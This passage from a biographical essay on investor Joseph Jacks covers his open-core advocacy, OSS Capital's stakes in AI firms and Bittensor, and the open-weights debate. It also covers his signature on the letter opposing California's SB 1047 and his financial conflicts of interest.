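The second summit moved online because of the pandemic. It took place from 16 to 18 December 2020, although an early version of Jacks's biography on Sustain gives the dates as 4 to 6 November. Attendance rose to more than 13,000, though joining a video event takes far less commitment than travelling to San Francisco. The video platform became the largest expense. Jacks planned another online summit for November 2021 and hoped to return to a physical venue in 2022. It is uncertain whether he held either event, and his 2024 WordCamp Asia biography describes only the first two summits.

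Jacks ran the Open Core Summit while investing in the kind of company it promoted, though his biographies call it vendor-neutral, and cloud providers and rival investors took part. Kismatic had a similar conflict of interest with KubeCon before giving that conference to a foundation.

### The dispute over open core

Some of Jacks's critics accept open source but deny that it is a way to make money. Chad Whitacre, head of open source at the software company Sentry, told TechCrunch that open source is a way to develop and distribute software, and that its licences place "severe limits" on how a company can make money. Sentry promotes "fair source" licences, which let companies publish their code but restrict competitors' use of it.

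Jacks said he agreed "completely" with Whitacre. He distinguishes open source from commercial open source and says that his firm invests only in the latter, to make money for its backers and himself. He still has to defend the narrower claim that giving away the core makes it easier to sell something else.

A problem with open core is that the company decides which features to leave out of the free version, so it has a reason to hold back the useful ones, and perhaps to refuse a volunteer's free version of something it sells. In 2019 the automation company Chef abandoned open core and made all its software open source. The notes to an interview with its co-founder Adam Jacob on The Changelog include a comment welcoming the decision because it "aligns the company with its core values".

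Jacks argues that the free core should be useful without limits, unlike a trial version, and that users should be able to extend it themselves. He also advises founders to state their commercial intentions early, so that nobody feels tricked later. These rules would make abuses less likely, but the company still decides which features are free and which are paid. Jacks does not think a project's author is "selling out" by starting a company, and he believes too much of the money from open source has gone to people who did not write it.

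Two companies Jacks admires, MongoDB and Elastic, provide the strongest evidence against him. He has often cited them as proof that open source can support large businesses, but by 2021 both had adopted the Server Side Public License, a source-available licence that Meeker helped write, to make it harder for cloud providers to sell their software as a service. Even if their programs created far more value than anyone could capture, a much larger competitor could still take the part they depended on. Jacks regarded such licences as a great improvement on fully closed code, but he refused to call them open source and thought investors who wanted to redefine the term were wrong.

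Jacks's forecasts have varied. In 2021 he told Rometsch that closed companies would still exist in 100 years and that both open and closed companies would succeed. He estimated that there were fewer than 2,000 commercial open-source companies, compared with hundreds of thousands selling software as a service. By 2024 he was predicting that open-core companies would replace closed ones. Sid Sijbrandij, the co-founder of GitLab, expects open-core companies to eventually make up 80 per cent of venture-funded startups, though he admits this may "take a long time". Sijbrandij also has a financial interest, as he launched his own fund for such companies, Open Core Ventures, in 2020.

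## How did he come to speak publicly about AI, and what has he argued?

Jacks came to AI as an investor. OSS Capital had a stake in an AI company by about 2022. In 2024, Jacks discussed open AI models in podcast interviews and signed a letter against a California safety bill. His most detailed statements are about Bittensor, a network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency for AI work. He has several financial interests in Bittensor.

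### Stability AI, Liquid AI and Nous Research

The earliest of these investments seems to be Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. It let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it. The Org lists Jacks as a pre-seed, or very early, investor in 2022. OSS Capital listed the company in its portfolio in October 2024 but didn't give the date or amount of the investment. The Org's date may be unreliable, since it also lists Jacks as starting work in technology in 2018, nearly a decade after he actually did.

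In December 2023, OSS Capital and PagsGroup, the family office of the investor Stephen Pagliuca, led a $37.6 million seed round for Liquid AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Liquid AI raises $37.6M to build 'liquid' neural networks* (2023). Daniela Rus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded the company that year with three other researchers. Latham & Watkins (2023), the company's law firm, put the round at $37.5 million and the company's value at $303 million. The other investors included Automattic, Bob Young and Tobias Lütke, who also back OSS Capital.

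Liquid AI is an awkward investment for a firm that says it backs only commercial open-source companies. Liquid AI kept the weights of its first general-purpose models private when it launched them in September 2024. It released later models for download, but under a licence that requires larger companies to pay.

Nous Research is closer to the firm's usual type. It became known for improving models that other companies had released, and it describes its mission as spreading open models and supporting their "unrestricted availability and use". CypherHunter's *Nous Research raised $5.2 million in a Seed funding round*, an entry on a cryptocurrency data site, dates the round to 10 January 2024 and names OSS Capital and Distributed Global as the leads.

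Much larger investors followed. In April 2025 the cryptocurrency firm Paradigm supplied almost all of a $50 million round for Nous Research, at a "token valuation" of $1 billion (Fortune, 2025). The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M*, from July 2026, reported a proposed valuation of $1.5 billion and named OSS Capital among the earlier backers. By October Nous had raised $90 million to sell businesses its Hermes agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user (Dina, 2026, *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*). OSS Capital has not published the size of its stake, but the stake is probably worth far more than the firm paid.

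Some of the firm's other AI investments look more like its older ones. In August 2025 it co-led a $3 million round for Tracel AI, which develops Burn, an open-source toolkit for building neural networks, according to F4 Fund.

### Bittensor

Bittensor is an attempt to produce AI without having one company employ the people who make it. It consists of subnets, each a continuous competition at one kind of work, such as training or running models. "Miners" do the work, "validators" score it, and the subnet's owner sets the task and the scoring rules. The network regularly creates new tokens, called TAO, and distributes them according to the scores.

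In a subnet that runs chatbots, for example, miners offer their computers, and validators send test questions and measure how quickly and accurately each miner answers. Better miners receive more TAO, which they can sell to pay for electricity and equipment. Much of the money therefore comes from people who buy the token, and a subnet can operate for some time with few paying customers. Tekin Salimi, whose firm dao5 was an early backer, regards this as the main danger. He told Khatri (2025), in the cryptocurrency investment newsletter *The Funding*, that some subnets would have to become profitable enough to survive without "subsidies in the form of TAO inflation".

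By April 2024, the TAO in circulation was worth about $3.7 billion, according to Fortune (2024). Jacks had become interested in Bittensor by then. Sami Kassab, a cryptocurrency analyst, recalled in *Announcing Unsupervised Capital* that he met Jacks early that year and that Jacks offered him a partnership at OSS Capital, where he could focus on Bittensor. Kassab later left to start a fund that invests only in Bittensor.

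It is less clear how much OSS Capital invested. An unconfirmed figure of $25 million, committed in January 2024, would fit within the $40 million that TechCrunch reported for the firm's three cryptocurrency ventures. The firm presumably bought tokens, since Jacks told Khatri that Bittensor itself had "raised zero dollars from venture capital".

In the same May 2025 interview, Jacks said rival projects had raised several hundred million dollars and produced far less. He thought many of them should become Bittensor subnets. His main example was Chutes, a subnet that runs AI models for customers and had processed nearly two trillion pieces of text within months. If investors valued it like Anthropic or Mistral, he said, it would "probably be worth $10 billion, maybe $15 billion".

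That estimate is weak. The amount of text shows that people used Chutes, but not what they paid, and new TAO helps cover the miners' costs. Nous Research, one of Jacks's own investments, had also moved away from Bittensor. The notes to *Could Bittensor End Up Being the Only Crypto/AI Project That Matters?*, an Unchained podcast episode with Jacks and Kassab, link to an item about Nous leaving Bittensor, and by 2025 Nous was using Solana, a different network, in training its models.

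Jacks told Khatri that the largest holder of TAO had about 500,000 tokens worth $175 million, or about $350 each. By mid-December 2025, just after Bittensor halved the rate at which it issues new tokens, the price had fallen about 22 per cent to $272 (Fortune, 2025).

### Is Llama open source?

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, a large language model, and called it open source. Jacks discussed it on The Changelog on 31 July. The episode's description credits Meta with "generosity" but puts "open source" in quotation marks. Jacks appears to have argued that the term is hard to apply to weights because they differ in kind from source code, though the show notes list only the topics discussed, not his reasoning.

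A programmer with a program's source code can read how it works, change a line and build a new version. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Someone who downloads them can run the model and adjust it with further training, called fine-tuning. To rebuild it from scratch, they would also need the training data, the code that processed it and enormous computing power.

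Llama's licence is a second difficulty, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission and forbids some uses. An open-source licence can't impose either restriction. ITPro's *'I find it a pretty big turnoff'*, a report on an interview with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, noted that experts doubted whether Llama was fully open source.

The Open Source Initiative was still working on a definition of open source AI at the time. Its director, Stefano Maffulli, explained on Changelog's *What exactly is Open Source AI?* why the field needed one that everyone accepted. The definition the initiative adopted in October 2024 requires the weights, the code and detailed information about the training data, and Llama does not meet it.

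Jacks had earlier refused to call source-available licences open source, so doubts about Meta's wording would be consistent with that position. But he also shares part of Meta's argument. Zuckerberg's essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", which the episode's notes link to, compares Llama with Linux, and Jacks had compared Kubernetes with the Linux kernel in 2016.

### The letter against SB 1047

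California's Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to AI models that took a very large amount of computing and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, test for dangerous abilities, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The state could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care and so helped cause a disaster, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The legislature passed the bill in late August 2024, leaving the decision to Governor Gavin Newsom.

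Jacks signed *Open Letter*, headed "Please Veto Senate Bill 1047", as "Founder, OSS Capital". His signature is number 206 of 228, though at least four people appear twice on the list. The page's last update is dated 16 September 2023, but the year is wrong because the bill was introduced in February 2024.

The short letter, only a few sentences long, argues that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment and small businesses in California. The signatories say they support evidence-based regulation that makes AI safer in concrete ways, but they think the bill fails to meet that standard.

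The letter doesn't explain how a law about very expensive models would harm small companies, but some signatories did in messages below it. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA, wrote that open-source developers rely on models trained by large organisations, and that the bill would make it too risky for those organisations to release weights. This was a practical concern for OSS Capital because Nous Research had built its newest models on Llama 3.1 that August. Two of Nous's founders, Jeffrey Quesnelle and Shivani Mitra, also signed, and Quesnelle said the company had begun moving its offices out of California because of the bill.

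The bill's supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argued that the most powerful models might soon help someone make a biological weapon or attack essential services, and that developers should have to test for this before release. The leading companies had already promised to do so voluntarily. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, pointed out that the cost threshold exempted startups. Under the amended bill, someone who fine-tuned a large model would take over responsibility for it only if they spent at least $10 million on the fine-tuning.

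The amendments dealt with much of the direct burden on small companies, but Jain's objection was still reasonable. A company such as Meta would still have had to take reasonable care over cheaply modified copies of its model, even though it could not control them after release. It is uncertain whether Meta would have stopped releasing weights.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection, unlike the letter's, was that a law based on a model's size and cost could give the public false confidence, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who reveal dangers. It leaves out the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audits and the rule on liability for disasters. Jacks's view of the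 new law is unclear.

### Views on AI risk

Press reports and interviews contain little about how dangerous Jacks thinks AI is. His conversation on Unchained, probably from 2024, ended with a segment on the dangers AI poses to humanity and whether Bittensor could reduce them, but the published notes don't include his answer. The interview with Khatri is about investment. Jacks may have said more on X, where he posts as @JosephJacks_.

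Khatri describes a common belief among Bittensor's supporters that AI is too powerful for one company or government to control. Jacks's enthusiasm for the network suggests that he agrees, though he did not say so in that interview. The letter accepts AI regulation in principle, so his signature shows only that he opposed one bill.

### Are open weights like open-source software?

The argument for spreading control of AI resembles the one Jacks made in 2016 for giving KubeCon to a neutral foundation. But Bittensor is less neutral than such a foundation, because validators with more TAO have more influence over the scores, and three large investors in the token, including dao5, run validators.

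David Siegel, a co-founder of the investment firm Two Sigma, has made the comparison with software more fully. In Fortune (2026), he argued that students learn almost nothing from a system they cannot inspect, and that some of the world's most successful companies sell services on top of an open core. He warned that the most advanced AI models are now completely closed. Siegel has a financial interest too, since FinSMEs' *Liquid AI Raises $37.6M in Seed Funding* (2023) lists him among the investors in the round that OSS Capital co-led.

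Critics of the comparison often start with cost. Volunteers can write a useful program on ordinary computers and give it away at almost no expense. Model weights are just as easy to copy, but Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that training a model takes far more hardware and energy than a traditional open-source project. Artzi adds that if open developers have trained their models on the output of closed ones, as some closed companies claim, those companies have in effect covered part of the cost.

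Users of open models also have less say in how the models develop. An engineer can submit a fix to Kubernetes and see it in the next version, but someone who fine-tunes Llama creates a separate model, and Meta still decides how to train the next Llama. Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis Research, concluded that the properties that define open source "do not exist at the foundation model layer", meaning the large general models that others build on. The venture firm USV quoted him when it announced its investment in Pluralis, which is trying to let many people train a model together. Bittensor's training subnets have a similar aim, so Jacks may see Bittensor as an answer to this objection.

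The most serious difference concerns safety, because nobody can recall a model's weights after releasing them. Old copies of a program stay in circulation too, but when developers fix a flaw, users have good reason to install the new version because the flaw threatens them. Someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to replace it with a safer one, and can often remove its refusals with a little fine-tuning. A company that keeps its weights private can block that person or withdraw the model.

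Supporters of open models reply that secrecy also does harm. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter, wrote that AI safety research depends on open models. Quesnelle compared SB 1047 with the US government's attempt in the 1990s to restrict encryption as if it were a weapon, which many people now regard as foolish. But the comparison would not fit an AI model that could help design a disease, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it. The risk of releasing such a model also depends on how much it adds to what an attacker could already get elsewhere.

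Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), writing in the *Wisconsin Law Review*, treat AI openness as a tool and consider each component of a system separately, rejecting the choice between open and closed. Under this approach, a developer could publish its training code and test results while withholding the weights of a dangerous model. This weakens any general argument from open-source software, including Jacks's, because the benefits and risks of releasing one component may not apply to another.

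### Financial interest

Jacks could gain from Bittensor in several ways besides OSS Capital's own stake. He runs Latent Holdings, which operates subnets and builds tools for the network. OSS Capital led a $10.5 million round in July 2025 for Manifold Labs, another company that works on Bittensor. According to *TAO Synergies Appoints JJ as Advisor to Digital Asset Treasury Strategy* in The Tao Daily, a news site devoted to the network, Jacks also became an adviser to TAO Synergies, a Nasdaq-listed company that buys and holds TAO.

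Khatri told readers about the OSS Capital stake and Latent Holdings. The letter on SB 1047 listed only Jacks's title, so readers would have had to look up OSS Capital's portfolio to learn that other signatories ran a company he had funded.

These interests do not explain why he favours open source. He was arguing for it in 2018, about four years before his first known AI investment, and had worked at open-source companies long before that. He also already knew the idea behind Bittensor from the storage company Storj, whose payment network he had discussed in 2018.

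His financial interest matters more when he makes claims about Bittensor's value. He told Khatri that "Bittensor is to capitalism what Bitcoin is to fiat" (government-issued money). Such statements can raise demand for a token he profits from, and he has offered much less evidence for them than for his older claims about software companies, which he could at least support with a public list of revenues.
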